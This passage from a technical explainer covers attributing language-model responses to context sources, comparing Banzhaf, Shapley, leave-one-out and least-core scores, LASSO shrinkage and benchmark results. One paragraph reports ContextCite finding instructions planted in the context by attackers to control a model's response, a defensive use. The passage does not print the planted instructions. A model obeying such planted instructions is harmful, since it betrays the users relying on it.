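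An analyst could skip the regression and subtract the average score without a source from the average score with it, but this measures something different. With three of six sources kept, the masks that keep A1 average 0.72 and those that delete it average 1.22, so A1 scores −0.5, even though adding A1 to a context never lowers g. The score is negative because keeping A1 uses up one of the three places, and a random replacement would have helped more on average. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for half-size subsets, regression with columns of plus and minus one gives half this difference, apart from a factor close to one. The effect of using up a place is negligible with 50,000 training images, but with six passages it can make a helpful source look harmful.

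The shared constant matters when the analyst adds up coefficients to predict the effect of a deletion, because the prediction for deleting ten sources includes ten times whatever constant the software chose. Ilyas and colleagues predicted the effects of removing groups of 10 to 1,280 training images from the full set, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the true effects on CIFAR-10. Their fit included a sparsity penalty, which settles the constant by pulling most coefficients to zero. Assuming that most coefficients are zero is reasonable when most of 50,000 images are irrelevant to a given prediction, but less reasonable for a handful of retrieved passages that all concern the same question.

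A simple remedy for a short context is to include a dummy source that cannot affect the response, such as an unrelated sentence, and report every other coefficient relative to the dummy's. The difference between a source's coefficient and the dummy's is the source's average marginal contribution to sets of m − 1 other sources. Letting the number of kept sources vary also solves the problem.

### What changing the fraction did to the training examples found

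Ilyas and colleagues compared datamodels fitted on subsets containing different fractions of the training set, so their results concern training images, not passages in a prompt. For each test image, they looked at the training images with the largest coefficients. In one case, the datamodel fitted on 10% subsets found a set of near-duplicates of the test image that the 50% datamodel missed. In other cases, the 50% datamodel found similar images that the 10% one missed.

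They explain the difference with two kinds of photograph. For a typical one, such as a plane against a blue sky, a large subset will nearly always contain enough similar photographs for the model to get it right, so no single one of them appears to matter even though the group does. Smaller subsets sometimes lack the whole group, and the regression can then share the effect among its members. An unusual photograph may depend on a handful of training images. A small subset leaves out so much else that it is hard for the regression to isolate those few, so larger subsets work better.

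The formula for repeated sources predicts the first half of this account. Each of ten interchangeable copies scores 39% of their joint effect at p = 0.1 and 0.2% at p = 0.5. A drop of that size would easily push near-duplicate images out of the top few coefficients, even though they are not perfectly interchangeable. A simulation in the paper, using linear regression on data with overlapping groups, is consistent with this account, since smaller fractions predicted better for large groups and larger fractions for small ones.

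The image comparisons are weaker evidence because they are a few displayed examples judged by eye. Ilyas and colleagues also wrote that they had no precise theory of what the fraction does. Later the same year, *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) characterised the fitted datamodel exactly in terms of Fourier coefficients. For masks, these are the weights on products of centred columns.

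## What the penalty, the score's scale and a small number of masks do to the coefficient

For the coefficients to match the Banzhaf values exactly, the regression must be fit to every mask without a penalty. ContextCite uses a penalty and a small sample of masks, so its coefficients differ from the Banzhaf values. The Banzhaf values themselves depend on the scale chosen for the response score.

### How much the LASSO subtracts

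Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the surrogate with scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. With n masks, scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.Lasso* minimises

(1 / 2n) × Σ [g(v) − ĝ(v)]² + alpha × Σ |βᵢ|

The first term is half the average squared residual. The second is the penalty, scaled by alpha, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues always set to 0.01.

Over all the fair-coin masks, the columns are uncorrelated and each has variance 1/4. Moving one coefficient a distance t from its Banzhaf value therefore adds t²/8 to the first term. If the move is towards zero, the penalty falls by alpha × t. The sum is smallest at t = 4 × alpha, so the LASSO moves every Banzhaf value towards zero by 4 × alpha and sets any value within 4 × alpha of zero to zero.

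Some software first standardises the columns, dividing each by its standard deviation, which here is 1/2. The penalty then applies to half of each coefficient, so the shrinkage in the original units is 2 × alpha.

In general, the shrinkage for an uncorrelated column is alpha divided by the column's variance. Scikit-learn's documentation gives an example with inputs 0, 1 and 2, outputs equal to the inputs, and an alpha of 0.1. Least squares would give a slope of 1. The inputs have a variance of 2/3, so the slope should fall by 0.15 to 0.85, which is the value the documentation reports.

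At an alpha of 0.01, the shrinkage is 0.04 for raw masks or 0.02 for standardised ones. This is tiny compared with A1's 1.65, but it matters when a fact is repeated many times. With ten copies of one fact, each worth about 0.013, the LASSO scores all ten exactly zero.

If the software divides g by the number of tokens in the response before the fit and multiplies the coefficients back afterwards, the shrinkage in the original units grows by the same factor, so it is 50 times larger for a response of 50 tokens. The implementation notes from Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the alpha but don't mention standardising or dividing by length, so an analyst has to check both in the version of the code they run. The table shows what each combination of these two choices would do to the six-source example, fitted to all 64 masks with an alpha of 0.01.

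| Fit | A1, A2, A3 (each) | B, C (each) | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.65 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Standardised masks | 1.63 | 1.98 | 1.78 |
| Raw masks | 1.61 | 1.96 | 1.76 |
| Standardised masks, g divided by 50 tokens | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Raw masks, g divided by 50 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here the penalty subtracts the same amount from every score it doesn't reduce to zero, so those sources stay in the same order, but the ratios between their scores change. B's score is 1.2 times A1's in the first row and 1.5 times A1's in the fourth.

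Shrinkage is larger when p is not 0.5, because the mask columns vary less. At p = 0.9 it is about 11 × alpha for raw masks and 3.3 × alpha for standardised ones. Each A has a p-weighted Banzhaf value of 0.066 at that p, so the LASSO would drop all three with raw masks and keep them with coefficients of 0.033 with standardised masks.

To recover the Banzhaf values, an analyst can use the LASSO only to select sources, then fit an ordinary regression to those sources. If the regression uses all the fair-coin masks, it gives their Banzhaf values exactly, because leaving out a source does not change the other coefficients.

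### Adding the penalty to the Shapley kernel

Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe Kernel SHAP as a LASSO in which each mask is weighted by the kernel. If the fit also omits the two constraints, the coefficients in the six-source example sum to 10.6 instead of 12.4, even without the penalty. An alpha of 0.01 lowers each coefficient by a further 0.025 and the sum to about 10.45, and a larger alpha lowers the sum more.

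If the constraints are enforced instead, the LASSO returns the Shapley values of 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8 at any alpha. The coefficients must then sum to 12.4, so their absolute values sum to at least 12.4, and to exactly 12.4 when no coefficient is negative. All six Shapley values are positive, so no other coefficients that meet the constraints have a smaller penalty.

This no longer holds if even one source has a negative effect. Suppose a seventh passage contradicts the response and always lowers g by 2, so that its Shapley value is −2 and the total effect is 10.4. At an alpha of 0.1, the constrained LASSO would give the seventh passage a score of −1.16 and lower each of the other six scores by 0.14. The scores still sum to 10.4, but none equals its passage's Shapley value.

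A third version, which Lin and colleagues tested for Kernel SHAP, uses the LASSO as a filter and then fits the constrained regression to the sources it keeps. If the filter dropped E from the six-source example, the constraint would still require the other five to sum to 12.4. The fit would divide E's 1.8 equally among them, giving each A 2.56 and B and C 2.36 each, even though E is unrelated to them.

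With few runs, the filtered version was as accurate as Lin and colleagues' own estimator on a poisoned subset of MNIST, but its error grew as they added runs. They think the filter missed one of the poisoned examples, so the second regression did not include it and more runs could not correct the omission.

### Log-odds, log-probability and probability

Suppose a response has log-odds of −6 without any context, and each of two passages adds 4. On the log-odds scale, each passage scores 4 under every semivalue because its marginal contribution is always 4. If the analyst instead records the probability of the response or its logarithm, each passage's marginal contribution depends on whether the other passage is present.

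| Scale | Neither passage | One | Both | Single-source score | Banzhaf value | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −6 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Log-probability | −6.00 | −2.13 | −0.13 | 3.88 | 2.94 | 2.00 |
| Probability | 0.002 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.76 |

On the probability scale, the two passages appear to complement each other, as B and C do. On the log-probability scale they appear partly redundant, and on the log-odds scale they are independent. The model behaved identically in all three rows, so the interactions come from the choice of scale. The dependence on p also comes from that choice. On the probability scale, each passage scores about 0.12 when p is near 0 and 0.76 when p is near 1.

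Multiplying g by a constant rescales every semivalue, and adding a constant leaves every semivalue unchanged. Only a nonlinear change of scale, such as taking a logarithm, creates or removes interactions. The LASSO, however, is sensitive even to multiplication. On the probability scale, each A in the six-source example has a Banzhaf value of 0.165, and a shrinkage of 0.04 would remove about a quarter of it.

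The six-source example has a different order of Banzhaf values on each scale.

| Scale | A1, A2, A3 (each) | B, C (each) | E | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.65 | 2.0 | 1.8 | B and C, E, As |
| Log-probability | 1.18 | 0.48 | 0.68 | As, E, B and C |
| Probability | 0.165 | 0.176 | 0.274 | E, B and C, As |

All three scales rank contexts in the same order, since log-odds and log-probability rise whenever the probability does, but they weight improvements differently. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, the same as going from 50% to 91%, but adds only 0.009 to the log-probability. B and C have most of their effect after an A has already made the response fairly likely, and of the two logarithmic scales, only log-odds gives such improvements much weight.

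Log-odds suit a linear surrogate because two independent pieces of evidence each multiply the odds by some factor. Their effects therefore add on the log-odds scale, and the surrogate can represent them exactly. But a user deciding whether to trust an answer may care more about the probability, which rises by only 0.9 percentage points when a passage takes the response from 99% to 99.9%.

For long responses, log-odds and log-probability hardly differ, because the exact wording of a long answer is improbable even with the full context. At a probability of 1%, the two scores differ by only 0.01. The choice between them matters most for short or predictable responses, and for single statements within a response, where the model may be nearly certain of the next few words.

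### What research on the choice of utility found

Researchers who score training examples have the same problem with the utility, their name for the score recorded for each subset. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) scored the training examples of eight datasets twice, using the trained classifier's accuracy as the utility and then its F1 score. They estimated the values five times for each combination and compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

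With Shapley values, the correlation ranged from 0.95 on one dataset to −0.19 on the Titanic dataset and −0.47 on a credit dataset. Banzhaf values gave 0.97, 0.94 and 0.87 on the same three, and were more stable on seven of the eight datasets. On the eighth, Pol, their correlation was 0.40, compared with 0.67 for Shapley values. A third semivalue, which puts more weight on small subsets, behaved much like the Shapley value.

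Tamine and colleagues explain the changes geometrically. Many measures of a yes-or-no classifier depend only on how often it predicts "yes" and how often it does so correctly. To a first approximation, each measure is a weighted sum of these two quantities. Because semivalues are linear, an example's score is then the same weighted sum of its scores for the two quantities. Each example can be plotted as a point on a plane, with those two scores as its coordinates. Each utility corresponds to a direction on the plane, and the ranking is the order of the points along that direction. A dataset is robust if the direction can rotate far before many points change order.

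This method would work for a context if the analyst wanted to combine two response scores, such as the log-probabilities of two sentences, with adjustable weights. It doesn't cover a switch from log-odds to probability, which is not a weighted sum of fixed parts. Banzhaf values may not be stable under such a change of scale either. In the six-source example, switching from log-odds to log-probability completely reverses their order.

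Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, argue that analysts make many choices about the utility that have no effect on the final trained model but can move a lot of credit between examples. One such choice is how to treat very small subsets. A regression with 100 variables has no unique solution on fewer than 100 examples, so the analyst has to decide what those subsets are worth. They note that opendataval, a software package for data valuation, by default ignores subsets of fewer than five examples, whatever the learning algorithm or dataset.

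A language model returns a probability for any shortened prompt, so an analyst doesn't have to decide whether a context is usable. They might still decide that a single sentence is not, and treat it as an empty context. In the six-source example, this would change the Shapley values from 2.2 to 1.6 for each A, from 2.0 to 2.72 for B and C, and from 1.8 to 2.16 for E, moving the As from first place to last. The Banzhaf values would become 1.91 for each A, 2.68 for B and C, and 2.36 for E, with the ranking unchanged. With 98 sources, treating one-sentence contexts as empty would hardly affect the Banzhaf values.

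How the analyst deletes text also affects the coefficients, though less obviously. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that they could have replaced deleted sources with a placeholder. For HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several short documents, they keep a document's title whenever at least one of its sentences remains. The title then acts like a fact repeated in every sentence of the document. If the title of a four-sentence document adds 3 to the log-odds, it raises each sentence's coefficient by 0.375, regardless of the sentence's content.

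Diehl and Wilson also show that a biased analyst can, with little computation, search through defensible utilities for one that favours a chosen group. They measure the advantage by the group's total value, its members' ranks, or the share of the group that remains when the analyst discards the lowest-scoring examples. The first measure applies directly to paying publishers. If a platform divided a payment in proportion to Banzhaf values, E's publisher would get 17% on the log-odds scale, 13% on log-probability and 24% on probability. B's publisher would get 19%, 9% and 16% on the same three scales.

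This kind of gaming is easier with contexts than with training data. Every scale uses the same recorded probabilities, so trying another takes a fraction of a second and no new runs of the model. An analyst can check for it just as easily by refitting on all three scales and seeing whether the ranking holds. A platform that pays publishers should probably also choose its scale before it knows whom each scale favours.

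### Chance correlations in a small sample of masks

Two columns of independent coin flips are uncorrelated over all the masks, but in a sample of 32 masks their correlation is typically about 0.18 in either direction. A context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs of columns, and the most strongly correlated pair will usually reach about 0.6.

These correlations move credit between sources. Suppose one sentence adds 4 to the log-odds, another adds nothing, and their columns have a correlation of 0.18. Masks that keep the second sentence will also tend to keep the first, so their average score will be about 0.7 higher than that of masks that drop the second. A regression that includes both columns can separate the two effects if it has enough masks. But 32 masks are too few for 98 sentences, so the penalty determines how the credit is divided.

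Thirty-two masks can be enough because, when only k of the d sources matter, the number of masks a LASSO needs grows roughly in proportion to k × log d. The constant of proportionality can be large. In four experiments that trained models from scratch on poisoned data, Lin and colleagues used between 8 and 16 times k × log₂ d runs. For a context of 98 sentences in which two matter, those multiples would give about 106 to 212 masks. A context may need fewer, because their scores contained training noise, which is absent when scoring a fixed response.

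Lin and colleagues guard against chance findings with knockoffs. For each training example they add a second column, the knockoff, which is generated by the same kind of coin flip but never used to select data, so any coefficient on it is due to chance. They keep an example only if its coefficient exceeds its knockoff's by a large enough margin. In the four experiments, between 95% and 100% of the examples they flagged were poisoned, but the share of poisoned examples they found ranged from 54% to 100%. An analyst could do the same with passages without extra model runs, though doubling the number of columns makes a 32-mask fit even less determined.

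Interactions between sources also add noise. In a sample of masks, the product of B's and C's centred columns correlates by chance with the single columns, so part of the interaction is included in the coefficients. In the six-source example, with 32 masks and no penalty, each coefficient has an error of about 0.7 by the standard large-sample formula. The gap between B and A1 is 0.35, so a single fit could easily put them in the wrong order. Six sources have only 64 possible masks, so running all of them removes this error with twice as many runs.

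### Paired masks and the accuracy of Kernel Banzhaf

Kernel Banzhaf, the estimator from Liu and colleagues, reduces this noise by following each random mask with its complement. In centred coding, the complement reverses the sign of every column but leaves the product of any two columns unchanged. Pairwise interactions and the constant therefore cancel exactly, and only interactions among an odd number of sources (three, five and so on) can still cause errors. In the six-source example, the only interaction left is the one among the three As. By the same formula, each coefficient's error is about 0.4 with 16 pairs of masks, compared with 0.7 with 32 unpaired masks. Matching that without pairing would take almost three times as many runs.

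Liu and colleagues tested the estimator on eight tabular datasets with between 8 and 241 features. Allowing 20 masks per feature, they compared the estimator with Wang and Jia's maximum sample reuse and with Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates each feature separately by averaging a few of its marginal contributions. The table gives the median error over 50 runs, where the error is the squared length of the error vector divided by the squared length of the vector of true values.

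| Dataset (features) | Monte Carlo | Maximum sample reuse | Kernel Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (8) | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 |
| Adult (14) | 0.0116 | 0.0482 | 0.0006 |
| Bank (16) | 0.0169 | 0.0512 | 0.0012 |
| German Credit (20) | 0.0158 | 0.0511 | 0.0009 |
| NHANES (79) | 0.0019 | 0.0496 | 0.0000 |
| BRCA (100) | 0.0114 | 0.0533 | 0.0005 |
| Communities and Crime (101) | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 |
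| TUANDROMD (241) | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 |

An error of 0.05 means that the vector of errors is about 22% as long as the vector of true values, and an error of 0.001 means about 3%. Maximum sample reuse did worst on every dataset, with an error close to 0.05 on most of them. Chance correlations between features in the masks would produce roughly that error on their own. Even if the effects were additive, with each feature changing the score by a fixed amount independent of the others, the difference between the average scores with and without a feature would include some of the other features' effects. With 20 masks per feature, the resulting error is about 0.05. Regression removes this error completely when the effects are additive.

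Regression's advantage should therefore shrink when sources interact strongly. Liu and colleagues' error bound grows with the part of the score that a linear function cannot reproduce. The small errors in the table suggest that the models they tested were close to additive, at least in this sense. A context full of repeated facts would probably be harder to fit.

Kernel Banzhaf also has no penalty and needs more masks than sources. At 20 masks per source, the 98-sentence Antarctica context would take 1,960 runs, about 60 times as many as ContextCite used. An analyst could instead fit a LASSO to 32 runs with complementary masks. The pairwise interactions would still cancel, but the accuracy figures in the table would not apply.

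## What experiments on language models show

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that unweighted regression was better than Kernel SHAP at identifying the sentences whose removal makes a language model's response less likely. This helps an analyst choose a method, but it does not show whether Banzhaf or Shapley values describe the model better, because the two methods probably differed in more than their weights and the test favours some scores over others.

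### How ContextCite performed in its benchmarks

The main benchmark used responses from two small models released in 2024, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples each from HotpotQA, TyDi QA and CNN DailyMail. TyDi QA asks questions about a whole Wikipedia article, and CNN DailyMail asks for a summary of a news story. The average context had 32 sentences in CNN DailyMail and 166 in TyDi QA, where the longest had 872. The researchers scored the context separately for each sentence of a response and averaged the results.

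The experiments used two measures. The top-k log-probability drop is how far the log-probability of the response falls when the k highest-scoring sentences are deleted from the full context, with k set to 1, 3 or 5. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses random masks. The predicted effect of each mask is the sum of the scores of the sentences it keeps, and the LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities.

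With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning, and it improved further with up to 256 masks. Attention weights came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. Tests with Mistral-7B, and a smaller test with Llama-3-70B, gave the same overall result. The LDS was lower when the sources were single words, perhaps because a response depends on more words than sentences, or because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

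Leave-one-out was also a baseline. No method can beat it at k = 1, because it deletes each sentence in turn and records which deletion lowers the log-probability most. ContextCite's advantage there is that it needs only 32 runs, while leave-one-out needs an average of 166 on TyDi QA. At k = 3 or 5, another method can do better than leave-one-out, for example by finding all the copies of a repeated fact.

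Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested whether ContextCite could find instructions planted in the context by an attacker. It ranked the planted text first in 90% of handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, 85% of computer-optimised attacks on the same model and about 99% of optimised attacks on Llama-3-8B. The first two sets had only about 20 examples each. Any semivalue would probably do well here, because a sentence that controls the response has a large marginal contribution whatever else is present. Several copies of the attack would be a harder test, because fair-coin scores shrink quickly as the number of copies grows.

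Low scores can be hard to interpret. In one published example, Llama-3-8B was asked which party the Australian politician Sir Robert Askin represented, and it correctly named the Liberal Party. The highest score for any sentence in the article was 0.039, and the next was 0.013. Perhaps the model could already answer without the article, or perhaps the article mentions the party so often that any half of its sentences is enough to answer the question. Both explanations fit the coefficients, but running the model once with no context would distinguish between them.

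### The comparison with Kernel SHAP

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with Kernel SHAP in an appendix, using the same setup as their wider benchmarks. They used the LASSO version of Kernel SHAP from the shap software package and judged both methods by the top-k log-probability drop. ContextCite consistently found sentences whose removal had a larger effect, especially when there were few masks.

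They conclude that the equal-weight fit produced a more faithful surrogate. However, the top-k drop depends only on which sentences have the highest scores, so a surrogate could pick the right three sentences and still get the size of the scores wrong or predict the effects of other deletions badly.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. Kernel SHAP normally draws its masks according to the kernel instead of by fair coin flips, so the two methods probably ran the model on different contexts. The paper doesn't report how the package drew its masks or how strong its penalty was. A penalty can shrink the two sets of coefficients by different amounts, and Kernel SHAP may have forced its scores to add up to the total effect.

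The difference in sampling could explain much of the gap at small budgets. If an analyst draws 32 masks from the kernel for a context of 98 sentences, about three masks will keep only one sentence and about three will delete only one. If only two sentences matter, there is about a 6% chance that at least one of the three single deletions removes one of them. Nearly a fifth of the runs would therefore give almost no information about which sentences matter, whereas each fair-coin mask has a 50% chance of keeping exactly one of the two.

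The result is good evidence that ContextCite finds influential sentences better with a few dozen runs. It is much weaker evidence about exact Banzhaf and Shapley values, which neither method computes from 32 masks.

### Which scores each test favours

The six-source example applies the top-k test to exact scores. Leave-one-out and Banzhaf values rank the As last, and Shapley values rank them first. The table gives the fall in log-probability after deleting the top sources in each order.

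| Sources deleted | Drop with the Banzhaf or leave-one-out order | Drop with the Shapley order |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.22 (B) | 0 (A1) |
| Top 3 | 0.91 (B, C, E) | 1.46 (A1, A2, A3) |
| Top 5 | 0.91 (B, C, E, A1, A2) | 5.20 (A1, A2, A3, B, C) |

The Banzhaf order does better at k = 1, where orders that agree with leave-one-out score higher. The Shapley order does better at k = 3 and k = 5 because following it removes every copy of the repeated fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite outperformed Kernel SHAP throughout. Perhaps groups of copies rarely mattered in their data, or the Kernel SHAP estimates were too noisy to identify them.

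A test that keeps the top sources instead of deleting them can reverse these results. Keeping only the top source gives the response a probability of 0.401 with the Shapley order, which keeps A1, and 0.001 with the Banzhaf order, which keeps B. Keeping the top four raises the probability to 0.996 with the Banzhaf order, because they include B, C, E and one of the As. The probability stays at 0.401 with the Shapley order, because its top four are three As and only one of B and C.

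Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind for ContextCite alone. They kept the highest-scoring sentences, or on HotpotQA the documents containing them, and had Llama-3-8B answer the question again. The answers improved on HotpotQA and on Natural Questions, a set of Google queries paired with Wikipedia articles. One likely reason is that the model had found the right passages the first time but misread them among the irrelevant ones, since keeping the wrong passages would not have helped.

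The LDS depends on how the tester draws the masks. Unweighted regression on all fair-coin masks finds the linear surrogate whose predictions correlate best with the recorded response scores. If the test also uses fair-coin masks and ordinary correlation, no other set of scores can correlate better than the Banzhaf values. The LDS uses rank correlation, so this isn't guaranteed, but the Banzhaf values have a similar advantage. For the six-source example, the table shows the ordinary correlation between the actual response scores and the sums of the kept sources' scores.

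| Scores used to predict | Test masks with p = 0.5 | Test masks with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf values | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Shapley values | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 0.55 | 0.97 |

At p = 0.5, the Banzhaf and Shapley values predict almost equally well, although they rank the sources differently. A high LDS is therefore weak evidence for one over the other. At p = 0.9, leave-one-out scores predict much better than both, because most test masks delete one source or none.

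### Exact Shapley values for six retrieved documents

*MaxShapley* reports experiments with six documents per question, few enough to compute Shapley values exactly by scoring all 64 subsets. The test set has 100 questions each from HotpotQA and MuSiQUE, which both require combining facts, and 95 from MS MARCO, which contains Bing searches. Two people labelled which documents were relevant to each question.

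A language model writes a new answer from the documents in each subset, and a judge, also a language model, grades the answer from 0 to 1. The subset's score is this grade, not the probability of a fixed response. The main results use GPT-4.1 nano, and some use Claude Haiku 4.5.

To compare a method with the human labels, the researchers took as many of its top-scoring documents as there were relevant ones. They then computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents in both groups divided by the number in at least one. The index is 1 when the groups match exactly. If two of six documents are relevant, choosing two at random gives about 0.24 on average.

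Leave-one-out scores did poorly by this measure. On HotpotQA, their Jaccard index was 0.52 when the researchers deleted whole documents. It fell to 0.26 when they deleted single sentences and averaged the results within each document, which is close to what random choice would give if two documents are relevant. One likely reason is that another sentence often supplies the same information as the deleted one. AttriBoT, a method from Fengyuan Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, approximates leave-one-out scores with less compute by running a smaller model in place of the original, but even a perfect approximation would still assign no importance to duplicated evidence.

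Kernel SHAP was the strongest of the general approximations to the Shapley value, but it saved little computation with so few documents. On MuSiQUE, it needed at least 15 times as many tokens as the paper's own method to reach a similar Jaccard index. The paper's method used 5.4% of the tokens needed to score every subset, so Kernel SHAP used about 80% or more. Scoring all 64 subsets would not take much more computation and would avoid sampling error.

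The paper also cites 2025 work by Nematov and colleagues, who found that Kernel SHAP was more accurate and needed less computation than other Shapley-based methods for attributing answers to retrieved documents. This supports using Kernel SHAP to estimate Shapley values, but it isn't evidence for choosing Shapley values over other semivalues.

The paper's method, which needs less computation than exact Shapley values, agreed better with the human labels, with a higher Jaccard index on HotpotQA and MS MARCO. One reason may be the judge's sensitivity to wording. In one example, the judge gave 0.3 to an answer, written from four relevant documents, that Connie May Fowler "was definitely a memoirist". After one irrelevant document was added, it gave 1.0 to a nearly identical answer without "definitely". Each grade stayed the same across ten runs, so repeated grading would not have revealed the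 problem.

Such an error affects some semivalues more than others. Suppose the judge's grade is off by 0.7 for the answer written from all the documents except one. The omitted document's leave-one-out score is then off by 0.7, its Shapley value by 0.12 and its Banzhaf value by 0.02. Wang and Jia recommended the Banzhaf value for this kind of noise, which arises here because the model writes a new answer for every subset. *MaxShapley* doesn't include Banzhaf values, although an analyst could compute them from the same 64 grades.

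### Shapley values without masks

The cheaper method, also called MaxShapley, never deletes documents and reruns the model. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates from 0 to 1 how well each document supports each point. The score of a set of documents is then

score of a set = Σ (weight of the key point) × (best support for it within the set)

This function has a simple exact Shapley value. Suppose three documents support one key point with ratings of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4. All three share the first 0.4 equally, and the two higher-rated documents share the remaining 0.6 equally. The documents receive about 0.43, 0.43 and 0.13, which sum to 1 before rounding.

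MaxShapley's Shapley values are exact, but they measure how well each document supports the answer, not whether it caused the answer. If the model knew a fact from training and ignored the documents, MaxShapley would still credit the documents that state the fact, whereas ContextCite is designed to give them little or no credit. Crediting those documents might make sense when paying publishers for relevant material, but it would be misleading when trying to find out why a model made a mistake.

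The function also treats documents that are needed together differently, because adding one document can never make another more valuable to add. In the six-source example, if the key points are "the chair is the member for Leith" and the name of that member, MaxShapley credits B and C for the point each one supports, even when the other is absent.

On MuSiQUE and HotpotQA, its rankings had a Kendall rank correlation above 0.5 with those from exact Shapley values for the graded answers, but the agreement was weaker on MS MARCO. The order of the documents also mattered. In 30 MuSiQUE examples, putting the two relevant documents first raised the Jaccard index by 0.12 compared with shuffling all the documents. Random deletion also changes positions, because removing earlier passages moves later ones closer to the start of the prompt, so part of a coefficient may reflect position.

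*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact Shapley values for a different function. It stores each context token with a numerical representation of the text before it. To score a response token, it finds the stored tokens whose preceding text is most similar to the text before the response token, and predicts the next token by a vote among them. A set of context tokens scores 1 if the vote gives the response token and 0 otherwise. Deleting a context token removes its vote, but the method never runs the language model on a shorter prompt.

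Xiao and colleagues report accuracy 11–23% better than earlier methods on two benchmarks for tracing individual words and numbers. Such tracing helps locate the evidence for a date or a name. But a context token can get positive credit only if it is identical to the response token, because any other token's vote counts against the response token. If the response names the member for Leith and only C contains that name, B cannot get positive credit for it, even though the model needed both passages.

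### Sharing credit so that no group is badly underpaid

Another way to divide credit is to look for the group of passages with the strongest complaint. Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026), in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, give each document a share of the total, then compare what each group receives with what it could have earned alone. The shortfall of a group S is

shortfall of S = (value of S alone) − (sum of the shares in S)

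The least core is the set of divisions that make the largest shortfall as small as possible. If several divisions qualify, the researchers can choose the most even one, called the egalitarian least core.

In the six-source example, the egalitarian least core gives exactly the Shapley values. The largest shortfall is still 4.4, because A1 alone can raise the response score by 6.6 but receives only 2.2 in credit, and the same is true of the other As. Giving A1 more credit would take it from another group with an equally large shortfall.

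The two methods can also disagree, for example when one document contains the complete answer and two others answer the question only when combined. Harris and colleagues built a synthetic test with this structure, using two to ten partial documents per question. The table shows the credit when a correct answer is worth 1, an incorrect one 0, and the scores have no noise.

| Method | Complete document, with two partial ones | Each of two partial documents | Complete document, with ten partial ones | Each of ten partial documents |
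|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Shapley | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.009 |
| Egalitarian least core | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Leave-one-out gives no document any credit because the model can still answer after any single deletion. With ten partial documents, the Banzhaf and Shapley values give almost all the credit to the complete document. The least core still splits the credit equally between the complete document and the partial documents as a group, because the partial documents are enough to answer the question without the complete one. This may suit a payment scheme, but it is less informative about which document's removal would affect the model's answer in a typical random context.

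The smallest possible shortfall here is 0.5, since two separate groups could each earn the full amount. Harris and colleagues found the same value in their experiments with ten documents. They used Gemini 3 Flash to answer each question from a subset of the documents, then made a second call to grade the answer as correct or incorrect. Their algorithm needed 30 to 60 calls to a language model instead of about 1,000.

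The main tests used 32 documents, too many to try every subset. One baseline drew 4,096 subsets by flipping a fair coin for each document, and used 8,192 calls. The new algorithm starts with a small collection of subsets and finds the best shares for those, then searches for a group with a larger shortfall and adds it to the collection. With a random search, it reached a shortfall similar to the baseline's on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult web-research questions, after a median of about 2,200 calls. When a language model proposed the groups to check, the algorithm needed only 64 to 145 calls, though the shortfall was often larger.

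The choice of subsets also changed which documents received credit. Random sampling gave some credit to 72% of irrelevant documents and none to 3.6% of the documents labelled as containing the full answer. When a language model proposed the subsets, at most 2% of irrelevant documents received credit, but up to 47% of the full-answer documents received none. Random subsets often contain an irrelevant document alongside a useful one, and the irrelevant document can share the credit for a correct answer.

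The evaluation used another 4,096 uniformly random subsets, so it mostly tested groups of about 16 documents. Small groups can have much larger complaints. Suppose a complete document receives 0.3 and the other 31 documents share the remaining 0.7 equally. A typical random group containing the complete document receives about 0.65, so its complaint is 0.35. The complete document alone has a complaint of 0.7, but uniform sampling would draw that subset only about once in four billion draws. Some versions of the algorithm include each single document as a subset at the start, which at least makes these complaints visible.

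### Comparing keep probabilities on the same responses

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used fair-coin masks in their ContextCite experiments, and neither *MaxShapley* nor Harris and colleagues varied the keep probability *p*. The later experiments used newer models than the 2024 Kernel SHAP comparison, but they were designed to answer different questions and did not repeat it. Measuring how often *p* changes the ranking in real contexts would require varying *p* while keeping the model, the responses and the deletion method fixed.

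With six documents, this takes no more runs than computing exact Shapley values. The analyst runs the model on all 64 subsets and records the log-odds of the original response each time. For each document, the analyst then averages the marginal contributions separately for zero, one, two, three, four and five other documents. Write m₀ to m₅ for these averages. The coefficient at any keep probability is

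coefficient at p = Σ C(5, s) × p^s × (1 − p)^(5−s) × m_s

where s runs from 0 to 5. The simple average of the six numbers is the Shapley value, m₅ is the leave-one-out score and m₀ is the single-source score. One set of runs therefore gives every score exactly, with no sampling error or penalty to confuse the comparison.

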